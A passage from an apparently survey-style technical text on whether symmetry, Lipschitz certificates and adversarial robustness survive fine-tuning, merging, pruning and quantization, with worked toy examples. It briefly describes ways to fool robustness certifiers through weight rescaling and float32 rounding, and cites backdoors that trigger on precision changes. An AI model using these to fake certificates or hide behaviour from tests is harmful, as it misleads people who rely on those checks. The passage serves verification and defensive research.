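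On the subspace, the augmented and constrained flows are the same, which we can check by repeating the earlier fine-tuning step on Model B, with its single example at x = 2. The plain gradient was (−8, 0), which took the weights from 1 and 1 to 1.4 and 1. Averaging this gradient with its swapped copy, (0, −8), gives (−4, −4), so the augmented step gives a = b = 1.2. Adding the mirrored example gave 1.4 earlier because we summed the two losses instead of averaging them. The constrained step also gives 1.2 if its coordinate c has unit length, meaning a = b = c/√2.

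Training on plain data does not protect evenness in this way. Further plain steps move a to 2 and leave b at 1, so more training on the same example never restores evenness.

The exception is data that are already symmetric, meaning that every transformed copy of an example occurs equally often without augmentation. The plain and augmented losses are then equal, and so are the two flows. A learned symmetry is therefore safe only while fine-tuning also uses augmentation or the new data are symmetric, and even then only under further conditions.

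### Conditions on the architecture

The theorem assumes that the transformations preserve lengths and that the loss stays the same when the prediction and the target are transformed together. It also assumes that the transformations form a compact group, which allows rotations but rules out unlimited shifts. Two other conditions matter more in practice.

An architecture may restrict its weights for reasons other than symmetry, such as to give image filters a certain shape. The compatibility condition requires that applying this restriction and averaging over the group give the same result in either order. A cross-shaped filter meets the condition under quarter turns, because a rotated cross is still a cross. A filter that allows a weight in only one corner fails it, because averaging spreads that weight over all four corners, three of which the architecture forbids. Fully connected, attention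 and residual layers generally meet the condition.

The trainable numbers must also be coordinates along perpendicular directions of equal length. Suppose Model B's code represents b as 2b′ and trains b′. The augmented gradient with respect to b′ is −8, so b′ moves from 0.5 to 0.9. This makes b 1.8, while a becomes 1.2, so the model is no longer even although the data are perfectly augmented.

Low-rank adapters fail this condition too. For example, an adapter β·(u, v) added to Model B's weights might start with β = 0 and randomly chosen u = 1 and v = 0.5, as is usual in LoRA. The augmented gradient with respect to β is −4 · 1 − 4 · 0.5 = −6, so β becomes 0.3 and the weights become (1.3, 1.15). Later augmented steps may make the weights equal again, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. An adapter made only of equivariant matrices would keep the symmetry whatever its weights.

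A new output layer is harmless on top of invariant features but needs care if the features rotate with the input, because an ordinary output layer with random starting weights is then outside the subspace before fine-tuning begins.

### Staying on the subspace and returning to it

A guarantee that weights starting exactly on the subspace will stay there is weak, because rounding alone can push them slightly off it. Whether they then return depends on the shape of the loss in the directions that break the symmetry.

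Nordenfors and colleagues prove that the constrained and augmented flows have the same resting points on the subspace. A point that is stable under the augmented flow is also stable under the constrained one. The converse fails, and they construct an example that works with just two weights. The model outputs exp(λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂), and the symmetry swaps the two inputs. The loss is minus the output times the label. The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have label −1, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have label 1. The average loss then simplifies to

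sinh λ₁ · sinh λ₂

This loss is a square on the subspace λ₁ = λ₂, with its minimum at zero, so the constrained flow settles there. But the loss is negative when λ₁ and λ₂ have opposite signs, so zero is a saddle point. Each step with learning rate 0.05 near this point multiplies the difference λ₁ − λ₂ by 1.05. A rounding error of 10⁻⁷ grows to 0.1 in about 280 steps, even though the data are exactly symmetric.

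The example is artificial because its loss has no lower bound, but it shows a real risk for exported models. Constrained training can settle at a point like this because it never moves in directions that break the symmetry, but fine-tuning the plain weights afterward can move in those directions.

In Model B, by contrast, each augmented step shrinks the difference a − b by a fifth, so augmentation would gradually repair a model that plain fine-tuning had left at a = 1.4 and b = 1. The theorems don't establish which behavior to expect from a given large network.

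A penalty can make the subspace attract the weights. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2025) adds a penalty to the augmented loss equal to γ/2 times the squared distance between the weights and the subspace. It proves that for any starting distance, a large enough γ makes gradient flow converge to the subspace exponentially fast, provided the loss is not too sharply curved. Without augmentation, the gradient can keep pushing the weights off the subspace, so the same penalty may only hold them at some distance from it.

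The experiments used small networks that classify handwritten digits, starting near the subspace for quarter turns. With γ = 1, the networks trained on augmented data stayed close to the subspace, while those trained on plain data drifted considerably. With γ = 0.0001, even the networks trained on augmented data drifted. Like the Parseval penalty, this penalty works only as long as people keep applying it.

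### Finite steps and random batches

Real training takes steps of finite size and computes each gradient from a small random batch. Finite steps alone don't break the invariance result, because the subspace is flat and a step along it stays on it at any learning rate. Random batches are a bigger problem. A batch usually contains some rotated copies of an image but not others, so its gradient has a component that points off the subspace.

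An experiment by Nordenfors and colleagues comes close to fine-tuning an exported model. They trained digit classifiers with invariance to quarter turns built in, then removed the constraint on the weights and continued training on augmented data. With gradients from the full dataset, the networks that met both architectural conditions were only about 10⁻⁷ from the subspace after 50 passes through the data. With random batches of 100 images, the distance was about 0.005 after 50 batches and later settled near 0.001. With one image per batch, the networks drifted much farther. These distances are between weights, so they don't show how much the predictions changed.

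For a small group, putting all four rotated copies of each image in the same batch keeps the step on the subspace, up to rounding, because the averaging argument then applies to each batch on its own. This isn't possible for continuous rotations, because no batch can contain every copy.

Nor does the theorem cover AdamW and similar optimizers, which rescale the step for each weight separately.

For training with random batches and random augmentation, *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves an exact equivariance result for averages over many networks whose starting weights come from a symmetric distribution. It also states that the individual networks are generally not equivariant. Fine-tuned copies that all start from the same weights on the subspace meet the condition, so the average prediction over all possible fine-tuning runs is equivariant. But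 people usually run one fine-tuned copy, which may have drifted away from equivariance.

*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) proves a similar result for networks that learn a probability distribution over their weights. This approach needs only one training run, but it still has to average predictions over many sampled networks to approach exact symmetry.

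Width can also reduce the effect of random sampling. *Symmetries in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Maass Martínez and Fontbona, 2024) studies networks that average the outputs of many units. It proves that, in the limit of infinitely many units, even plain training stays on the subspace if the data distribution is symmetric. In simulations with 5 to 5,000 units and labels from a symmetric target function, plain training left the subspace at small widths but stayed closer to it as width grew. When the target was not symmetric, plain training readily left the subspace and fit the target better, while augmented training stayed on it.

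### When the new task lacks the symmetry

The new task may require leaving the subspace. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) calls a model's symmetry correct if the task shares it, incorrect if it conflicts with the right answers, and extrinsic if it turns real inputs into ones that never occur in the task. An incorrect symmetry always hurts, while an extrinsic one may still help learning. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) gives an example of a task that contains all three. In digit recognition under rotation, the symmetry is correct for 0, incorrect for 6 and extrinsic for 4.

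An incorrect symmetry puts a lower bound on a classifier's error. An invariant classifier must give the same label to all inputs that the transformations turn into one another, so its error on such a group is at least the fraction of inputs that don't have the group's most common label. If 60% of the inputs in a group are 6s and the rest are 9s, the error is at least 40%.

For numerical targets, *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) gives the bound as the spread of the targets around their mean, after undoing the transformations. In the earlier task with targets 4 and 1, Model A misses each target by 1.5, so its mean squared error is at least 2.25. More data and longer training can't bring the error below that.

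Augmentation causes the same conflict. Model B with augmented data ends at a = b = 1.25 on this task and does no better than Model A. But whoever fine-tunes Model B can stop augmenting, and training then fits both targets, whereas with Model A they would have to change the graph.

The symmetry is often only slightly wrong. Santos-Escriche and colleagues point to noisy or biased measurements, and *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (2025) argues that real data rarely have as much symmetry as strict equivariance assumes. This objection applies to hard constraints in general, but it matters more in fine-tuning because the developer chose the symmetry before knowing the new task.

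However, a constraint reduces the number of functions that can fit a small dataset by chance. In *Data Augmentation vs. Equivariant Networks*, Wang, Walters and Yu (2022) derive upper bounds on forecasting error for physical systems. Under exact symmetry, the bound for strict equivariance is at least as tight as the bound for data augmentation. Under imperfect symmetry, a model with approximately the right amount of symmetry can do better than either. Wang et al. acknowledge that upper bounds can be arbitrarily loose, so this ranking need not hold for actual errors.

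*Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (Petrache and Trivedi, 2023) bounds a model's error in terms of how much symmetry is imposed on it. Let λ be the share of the transformations that the model respects exactly and n the number of training examples. For a finite group and enough data, the bound has one term that grows like λ^(2/d), where d is a dimension of the group, because a more symmetric model can fit fewer functions. Another term shrinks like 1/√(nλ), because a more symmetric model needs less data. The sum is smallest at some intermediate λ, which falls as n grows. The bound therefore favors more symmetry for small fine-tuning sets than for large ones, though Petrache and Trivedi don't expect it to be sharp.

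A strict constraint can hurt even when the task is exactly symmetric. In a network that adds up units of the form tanh(zx + c), forcing every unit to be even means setting z = 0, which makes the output constant. Yet tanh(x + 1) + tanh(−x + 1) is even, because changing the sign of x swaps its two units. Maass Martínez and Fontbona prove that such a restriction can rule out the best solution. *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (2025) proves that equivariance reduces what a network of a given size can express, but finds that a larger network can make up for this and still benefit from a simpler set of functions. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) cites evidence that strict constraints can make training harder even when a symmetric best solution exists.

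Designers have responded by relaxing the constraint, for example by adding an unconstrained path alongside the equivariant one. Model B already has this form, since it equals w|x| + vx, with w = (a + b)/2 and v = (a − b)/2. The plain step moves a from 1 to 1.4 and leaves b at 1, which sets v to 0.2. If v is unconstrained, fine-tuning can make the asymmetry arbitrarily large, so no guarantee of symmetry remains.

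A fixed cap on the asymmetric term gives a weaker guarantee that does survive fine-tuning. If the code computes w|x| + 0.1·tanh(v)·x, the outputs at 2 and −2 can't differ by more than 0.4 for any values of w and v. On the task with targets 4 and 1, the model's outputs can at best approach 2.7 and 2.3.

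## Merging, pruning, quantization and rounding

Merging, pruning and quantization change weights without following a gradient, so the results about gradient flow don't apply to them. Whether a property survives depends on which numbers the method changes and on the shape of the set of weights that have the property.

### Merging

When two fine-tuned versions of the same network are merged by averaging their weights layer by layer, equivariant layers stay equivariant because equivariant matrices form a linear subspace. Matrices with spectral norm at most 1 form a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its members, so their average also has norm at most 1. Orthogonal matrices form a curved set, and the average of two of them is generally not orthogonal.

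| Constraint on the weights | Shape of the set | Average of two members | Sum with any coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant | Flat subspace | Stays in the set | Stays in the set |
| Spectral norm at most 1 | Convex | Stays in the set | Can leave it |
| Orthogonal | Curved | Generally leaves it | Generally leaves it |

The last column matters because some merges are not averages. Task arithmetic, a common method, takes the weight changes from several fine-tuned versions of a base model and adds them all to the base. If a weight is 0.8 in the base and 1.0 in each of two fine-tuned models, the merged weight is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2, which exceeds a bound of 1 that all three models satisfied.

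The average of two orthogonal matrices, the identity and a quarter turn, has the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). It turns every vector by 45 degrees and shortens it to 0.71 of its length. The Lipschitz bound of 1 still holds, but the layer no longer preserves length. In a network with 20 such layers and no added constants, the margins shrink about 1,000-fold, and so do the radii calculated with L = 1. Recomputing L recovers the radii here because these layers shrink every direction equally. It doesn't help when the identity is averaged with a matrix that flips the sign of the second coordinate, because the average deletes that coordinate but still has a norm of 1.

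Merging the free parameters instead avoids the problem. In the two-dimensional Cayley layer, t = 0 gives the identity and t = 1 a quarter turn. Their average, t = 0.5, gives another rotation, so the merged layer is still orthogonal. *Orthogonal Model Merging* (2026) applies the same idea to models fine-tuned by multiplying frozen weights by trained orthogonal matrices. The method maps each orthogonal matrix to a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, averages those, and maps the result back to an orthogonal matrix. *CORAM* (2026) reports better results than this method on four sets of tests. Both papers aim at task performance rather than certificates.

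The same problem can arise within a single training run. LipNeXt's optimizer periodically moves the weights halfway back to where they were some steps earlier, which steadies training. Averaging the two sets of weights directly would break orthogonality, so Hu and colleagues multiply the earlier matrix by exp(½ΣΔ), where ΣΔ is the sum of the updates since then.

The weight settings that give a network a learned property can form a set of any shape. For example, a network that computes a·max(ux, 0) + b·max(−vx, 0) and trains all four weights is even, for positive u and v, exactly when au = bv. It computes |x| when all four weights equal 1, and also when a = 2, u = 0.5 and b = v = 1. Averaging these two even networks gives a = 1.5, u = 0.75 and b = v = 1. The merged network is not even, because it outputs 2.25 at x = 2 but 2 at x = −2.

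### Pruning

Deleting a connection can make a layer more sensitive. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), divided by √2, is orthogonal and has norm 1. Setting any one entry to zero raises the norm to 1.14. For example, deleting the −1 changes the output for the input (0.85, 0.53) from (0.97, 0.23) to (0.97, 0.60), because the negative entry no longer cancels part of the second output. If 20 such layers each lose one entry, the bound on the network's sensitivity grows from 1 to almost 15.

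Removing a whole neuron is safer than pruning single entries. Zeroing a row only deletes an output, and zeroing a column only ignores an input, so neither can make the layer lengthen a vector. The layer stops being orthogonal, but its norm stays at or below 1. Pruning single entries has a looser limit, which is the norm of the matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. In the example, that limit is 1.41.

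Pruning the free parameters B of a Cayley layer keeps its matrix Q orthogonal. But zeros in B generally don't produce zeros in Q, so pruning saves storage without making the layer run faster.

In a symmetric 3×3 image filter, the four corners share one parameter, so setting it to zero removes all four and preserves equivariance under quarter turns. If the filter has been exported as nine separate weights, deleting every weight below a given magnitude still removes or keeps all four corners together, because they are equal. Deleting exactly two of the nine weights may remove only two corners, which breaks the symmetry.

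### Quantized weights

A 45-degree rotation matrix has entries of ±0.7071. Rounding them to the nearest multiple of 0.25 gives ±0.75 and raises the matrix's norm from 1 to 1.06. Twenty such layers in sequence have a Lipschitz bound L of 3.25. Someone who still assumes L = 1 would calculate a certified radius of 0.71 for a margin of 1.0, but the correct radius is 0.22.

Quantizing the free parameter does less harm. The same rotation has t = 0.414, which rounds to 0.5. The layer then turns vectors by 53 degrees instead of 45, so its outputs change, but its norm is still 1. However, the program must compute Q from t at higher precision.

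Symmetry behaves similarly. A layer built from fixed equivariant matrices stays equivariant when its coordinates are rounded, as long as the matrices keep their accuracy. In Model B, exactly equal weights also round to the same number if they share a scale, but approximately equal weights may not. With steps of 0.25, a = 1.12 rounds to 1 and b = 1.13 rounds to 1.25, so rounding enlarges a difference of 0.01 to 0.25. Rounding can also remove a small asymmetry, since 0.95 and 1.05 both become 1. Whether rounding enlarges or removes a difference depends on the values of the weights after training.

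### Recomputing the bound

After pruning or quantizing plain matrices, we need their new spectral norms to get a valid certificate. The usual method, power iteration, starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv, rescaled to length 1, where W is the matrix. This turns v toward the direction W stretches most, and the factor by which W lengthens v is the estimate of the norm. That factor never exceeds the true norm, so stopping early underestimates the norm and overstates the certified radius.

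Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm of W from above. The spectral norm of WᵀW is the square of W's, and any matrix's spectral norm is at most its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The method therefore replaces W with WᵀW several times, computes the Frobenius norm of the result, and takes one square root for each replacement. Stopping early gives an L that is too large, which loses some certificates but never produces a false one.

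Here are both methods on the pruned matrix from above, whose norm is 1.1441, with power iteration starting from the vector (1, 0):

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 1.2247 |
| 1 | 1.1402 | 1.1502 |
| 2 | 1.1440 | 1.1442 |

Without any steps, the power estimate would suggest that pruning had left the norm at 1.

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) show that a robustness certifier can be badly wrong if it hasn't been formally verified. They tested the code that Leino and colleagues published in 2021 with a well-known method for training certifiable networks. They took an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) with no robustness training, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. The two changes cancel,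 so the model's behavior stayed essentially the same. Yet the code now reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found that changes within that radius could alter the model's classification of 8,682 of the images the code had certified.

The cause was one line in the power iteration that added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights are tiny, the vector is shorter than 10⁻⁹, so repeated division shrinks it and the estimated norm is far too small. An attacker could use this to publish a model with a false claim of robustness.

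Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code. They proved that the certifier, which uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, never issues a false certificate if the network itself runs in exact arithmetic. On three normally trained models, the old code's certified robust accuracy was only 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points above the verified figure, so the bug barely affected the results at the weights that ordinary training reaches. Exact fractions are slow, though, and the norms for a small CIFAR-10 model took 19 hours to compute.

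### Rounding while the network runs

Neural networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds values to a fixed number of significant binary digits: 24 in the standard float32 format, 11 in float16 and 8 in bfloat16. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that a network run this way has no Lipschitz bound. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close together. For instance, if values are rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.25, then 0.3749 becomes 0.25 and 0.3751 becomes 0.5.

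Lipschitz certificates are usually cautious, and Murray tested whether their slack absorbs such jumps in the verified certifier. He found false certificates for all three models, but in float32 only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and in float16 at radii from about 0.0004 to 0.009. At the radii people normally use, a search among ordinary images found no false certificates in float32.

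That changed when Murray altered the weights. The attack adds a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST model and subtracts its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two cancel almost perfectly, and added constants don't affect a Lipschitz bound. But float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.33 and then subtracting it leaves 0.3125. The altered model was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, the search found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The same attack on a CIFAR-10 model produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

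So the theorem that L bounds the network holds for every weight setting in exact arithmetic, while the size of the rounding error depends on the weights. Small rounding errors are in effect a learned property, and a certificate for a running network needs to measure them. Murray does this with a stricter test. In the notation used for certified radii, an image passes at radius ε if

M > √2·L·ε + E₁ + E₂

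where E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the image itself and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε. The test rejected every false certificate that the searches had found. It also rejects many that are probably true, because E₁ and E₂ assume the worst case in each layer. Running the network once more in float64, which keeps 53 binary digits, allows tighter bounds.

The table gives certified robust accuracy in float32. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

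| Test set | Radius | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case rounding | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its images have many pixel values and the radius is small by comparison, so rounding takes up more of the margin. Another network with the same hidden layers lost less than one percentage point on a different version of EMNIST. Murray also runs Gram iteration in float64 while tracking its rounding error, which cuts the calculation from 19 hours to about 20 seconds.

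The test certifies nothing in float16, because its error bounds are useful only when the number of inputs to a layer, multiplied by the format's relative rounding error, is small. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, that product is 1.5 in float16. This is partly a limit of the theory, because modern chips often multiply in float16 but add the products in float32, which Murray's analysis doesn't yet cover.

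The gap matters for large certified networks, which developers train at low precision to save time. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16 without trouble, since its layers only rotate and rearrange values. LiResNet, which estimates its norms by power iteration during training, sometimes overflowed in bfloat16 and needed float32. Stable training doesn't by itself make the certificates valid for a network that runs in bfloat16, which is even less precise than float16.

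Neither Tobler and colleagues nor Murray pruned a network or converted its weights to integers, so their results don't show how much those changes reduce certified accuracy. Murray does cite differential verification methods, which bound how far a pruned or quantized network's outputs can differ from the original's over a whole region of inputs. Those methods also assume exact arithmetic.

### Symmetry at low precision

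Rounding the values that pass between layers can break a symmetry that the weights respect. Suppose a layer outputs the vector (1, 0), which stays the same when rounded to steps of 0.25. If we first rotate the input by 45 degrees, the layer outputs (0.71, 0.71), which rounds to (0.75, 0.75), a vector 6% longer. A 90-degree rotation avoids this problem because it maps the grid of allowed values onto itself. But no finite grid maps onto itself under every rotation, since a small enough rotation always moves some point off the grid.

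Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Continuous Symmetry in Discrete Spaces*, measured the effect in a model that predicts the forces on a molecule's atoms. They compared the forces predicted for a rotated molecule with the forces predicted for the original molecule and then rotated the same way, and measured the difference in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström (meV/Å).

| Version | Equivariance error | Error in the forces |
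|---|---|---|
| float32 | About 0 | 21.2 |
| Ordinary 8-bit quantization | 5.23 | 102.4 |
| Degree-Quant, an 8-bit method for graph networks | 2.10 | 58.9 |
| Their method, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit values | 0.15 | 22.6 |

Zhou and colleagues' method rounds a vector's length and direction separately. In a simulation of moving atoms, the energy grew uncontrollably within 100 picoseconds under ordinary 8-bit quantization but stayed stable for a nanosecond under their method. They attribute the failure to broken symmetry. However, the ordinary 8-bit model's forces were almost five times less accurate, which could have destabilized the simulation by itself. The comparison also favors their method because their method included 80 passes of further training and ordinary quantization included none.

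An earlier experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized SO(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Efficient Molecular Property Prediction*, quantized only the part of the network that handles quantities without a direction. The equivariance error stayed at about zero, so the damage came from the part that handles vectors. Quantizing both parts with an earlier version of their method, which trained with a penalty on equivariance error, gave an error of about 2 meV/Å. Without the penalty, the error doubled to about 4 meV/Å. The architecture guaranteed the symmetry at full precision, but the quantized model learned some of it.

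Smaller reductions in precision can also make a model's layers fail an equivariance test. *Accelerating SO(2)-Equivariant Materials Models through Low-Precision Emulation* (2026) tested the rotation layers of two materials models in several formats. The layers passed in float32 and narrowly failed in TF32, a format for fast matrix multiplication with 11 significant binary digits. In bfloat16, they failed by a margin about a hundred times larger.

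The person running a model may not know which precision it uses. According to *E3J* (2026), the numerical library JAX may use half precision inside matrix products to save time. Most of the equivariance software tested there agreed with a float64 calculation to about 10⁻⁷, but the widely used e3nn agreed only to about 4 × 10⁻⁴ unless the user changed a default setting. The weights and the model's code were the same with either setting.

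Rerunning a model at higher precision helps identify the source of a symmetry error, because only rounding errors shrink. *How simple can you go?* (2025) did this with MD-ET, a molecular simulation transformer that learned rotational symmetry from data. Higher precision removed the random variation in the predicted forces, but the model still predicted larger forces for one half of all orientations, an error that came from the learned weights. An error that persists can also come from the measurement. In *Exact Symmetry as Algebra* (2026), the largest symmetry errors of the materials model MACE-MP-0 were the same in float32 and float64. They grew with the square of the distance the test moved the atoms, which showed that they came from the test.

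Changes in precision can also affect learned behavior unrelated to symmetry. Murray cites work by Szász and colleagues, who planted backdoors in neural networks that switch on when the arithmetic precision or the order of addition changes. Such a network can pass every test on the developer's computer and behave differently on someone else's. None of the experiments described here measured how well the effects of adversarial training or a language model's refusals survive merging, pruning or quantization. Tests of an altered copy for either property should use the precision at which the copy will run.

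## Fine-tuning experiments with image classifiers

Robustness from adversarial training is a learned property that researchers can measure before and after fine-tuning. In most experiments, they take an image classifier trained to withstand attacks, retrain some or all of its layers on ordinary images from a new task, and then attack the retrained classifier.

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in small steps, each chosen to raise the classifier's loss, while keeping the image within a set distance of the original. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still classifies correctly after the attack. True robust accuracy may be lower than the measured figure, because a better attack might cause errors that PGD did not.

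In most of these experiments, the attack may change each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by that much, the Euclidean distance is 1.74, about 12 times the radius of 36/255 used in most work on Lipschitz certificates. The percentages below are therefore not comparable with certified robust accuracy.

### Robustness and the number of retrained layers

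In *CARTL*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained two Wide-ResNets, a type of convolutional network. They transferred the larger from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and the smaller from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Each time, they froze the early blocks of layers, retrained the rest on ordinary images, and ran a 100-step adversarial attack on the network.

Retraining more blocks raised accuracy on the new task. Robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked images) rose at first, then fell quickly to near zero. The early rise probably reflects better accuracy overall, since a classifier that gets few ordinary images right can't get many attacked ones right. The drop came when retraining reached the earlier layers, whose features (the internal values they pass on) had been hard for an attack to disturb.

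The table shows the results of fine-tuning from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. The last two columns come from a version, described below, that limits the norms of the retrained layers.

| Blocks retrained | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy with norm limits | Robust accuracy with norm limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.2% | 25.2% | 83.7% | 26.3% |
| 6 | 86.9% | 25.4% | 86.9% | 28.0% |
| 8 | 90.8% | 18.5% | 90.9% | 30.0% |

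How much robustness remains also depends on the original and new tasks. With six blocks retrained and no norm limits, the network that moved from CIFAR-10 to SVHN had a robust accuracy of 11.5%, while one that moved from CIFAR-100 to German traffic signs had 30.3%. As with Model B, the fine-tuning was not meant to remove the property, but the new data contained no attacked images, so the loss did not penalize a drop in robustness.

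Even these figures come from a careful form of fine-tuning. The networks use batch normalization, which rescales internal values using running averages of their mean and spread, then applies a trained scale and shift. Software normally keeps updating the averages as new images pass through, even in layers whose weights are frozen. Chen and colleagues kept the averages fixed in the frozen layers and the scale and shift fixed in every layer. Without these precautions, robust accuracy was 14.4% instead of 18.5% with eight blocks retrained, and 3.9% instead of 11.5% on the move to SVHN. Ordinary accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point in both cases, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

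### Retraining only the last layer

Two years earlier, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, had obtained a more encouraging result by retraining only the last layer. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network had a robust accuracy of 22.8% under a 20-step attack. With a new last layer trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it reached 72.1% accuracy and 17.7% robust accuracy. An ordinarily trained network, retrained the same way, reached 83.1% accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The frozen layers thus carried over much of the robustness, but the robust network's accuracy on ordinary images was 11 points lower.

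They repeated the experiment with a network trained on ImageNet, allowing the attack only 5 brightness steps. Its robust accuracy was about 27% on ImageNet and 22.7% on CIFAR-10 with a new last layer. Reusing robust features saved a lot of computing, but adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself gave a much higher robust accuracy of 53.1%. But with very few images per class, a new last layer on frozen robust features did better than adversarial fine-tuning in both accuracy and robustness.

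However, retraining the last layer can reduce robustness. Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the final layers on ordinary images and found that the network stayed robust on the original task. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports that retraining the last layer from scratch improved accuracy but reduced robustness by a larger amount. Its explanation is that a robust network's features vary in robustness, so the outcome depends on which combinations of them the new layer uses. That fits the Lipschitz analysis, in which a new output layer can raise a frozen network's bound.

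Some apparent robustness is also an artefact of the attack. When Shafahi and colleagues added five hidden layers on top of an ordinary ImageNet network, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD rose from 0% to 6.6%. They suspected that the loss had become too flat for PGD to find a useful direction. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses a different loss, brought the figure back to 0%. A gain in robust accuracy after fine-tuning therefore needs checking with a second kind of attack.

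### Keeping robustness while retraining more layers

To retrain every layer without losing robustness, Shafahi and colleagues added a penalty to the loss. The penalty is λ times the distance between the features that the new network and the original compute for the same image. They trained only the last layer for 10,000 steps, then all layers for another 10,000.

| λ | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
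|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Last layer only, no penalty | 72.1% | 17.7% |

With a negligible penalty, training all layers for about 26 passes through the new data removed almost all the robustness. With λ = 0.005, the network kept as much robustness as when only a new last layer was trained, and was 7 points more accurate. But the penalty is another protection that exists only in a training script, and it requires the original network's features for every new image.

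Chen and colleagues limited the norms of the retrained layers instead. Their code divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm, then multiplies the result by β, which is at most 1. It also averages the outputs of two branches where the original network adds them. With eight blocks retrained, the method raised robust accuracy from 18.5% to 30.0% without lowering ordinary accuracy.

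With eight blocks retrained, robust accuracy was 17.6% at β = 1 and 29.3% at the tighter limit of β = 0.4. The original training of these networks had also prepared the early layers to give similar features for an image and its attacked copy. This preparation helped when people later retrained four or six blocks, but it requires the developer to decide in advance how many blocks others will retrain.

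The norm limits resemble a parameterization, and they suggest that controlling sensitivity during fine-tuning helps. But they don't produce a certificate, because the frozen layers have no useful bound and the code flattens each convolution's filters into a matrix whose norm can be smaller than the convolution's own norm. For example, a 3×3 filter with nine weights of 1/3 has a flattened norm of 1, but it multiplies the values of a uniform image by 3.

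The length of fine-tuning matters as well as the number of layers. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured robustness throughout fine-tuning and found that it first improves along with accuracy, then declines, so stopping early may preserve some robustness without any special method. Small modules that change the attention layers gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness than full fine-tuning or retraining only the last layer, so the layers nearest the output are not always the best ones to change.

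The same experiments found no such trade-off for robustness to natural changes in the data. This robustness stayed fairly stable and followed accuracy. Much of the work on "robust fine-tuning" concerns this kind of robustness. *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* (Tian, Smith and colleagues, 2023) pulls each layer's weights back toward their pretrained values after every step to keep the model accurate on sketches or foggy images. *VeFA* (2025) trains only scaling factors for the features and tests accuracy on other datasets. Good results on tests like these don't show that a model has kept its resistance to attacks.

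Another option is to repeat adversarial training on the new task, which renews robustness instead of preserving it. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that when the starting model is already robust, a one-step attack works nearly as well as a multi-step one and takes less compute, up to fairly large perturbations. According to *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025), when the starting model is not robust, adversarial fine-tuning often does much worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and sometimes little better than guessing, because the model starts adapting to the task only late in training. The paper's remedy is to vary the perturbation size during training.

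Releasing a model publicly gives attackers another advantage. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) considers attackers who download a public feature extractor and use it to design images that fool other people's classifiers built on it, even after fine-tuning. The goal is a single adversarially tuned extractor that stays robust across many tasks.

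Leaving a model's weights unchanged prevents forgetting. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies models that learn a new task from labelled examples in their input. It proves that, for a simple family of classification tasks, one adversarially pretrained transformer can approach the best possible robust prediction on each task using only ordinary examples. The result is for linear transformers, which are much simpler than those used in practice.

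### The missing test of a built-in Lipschitz bound

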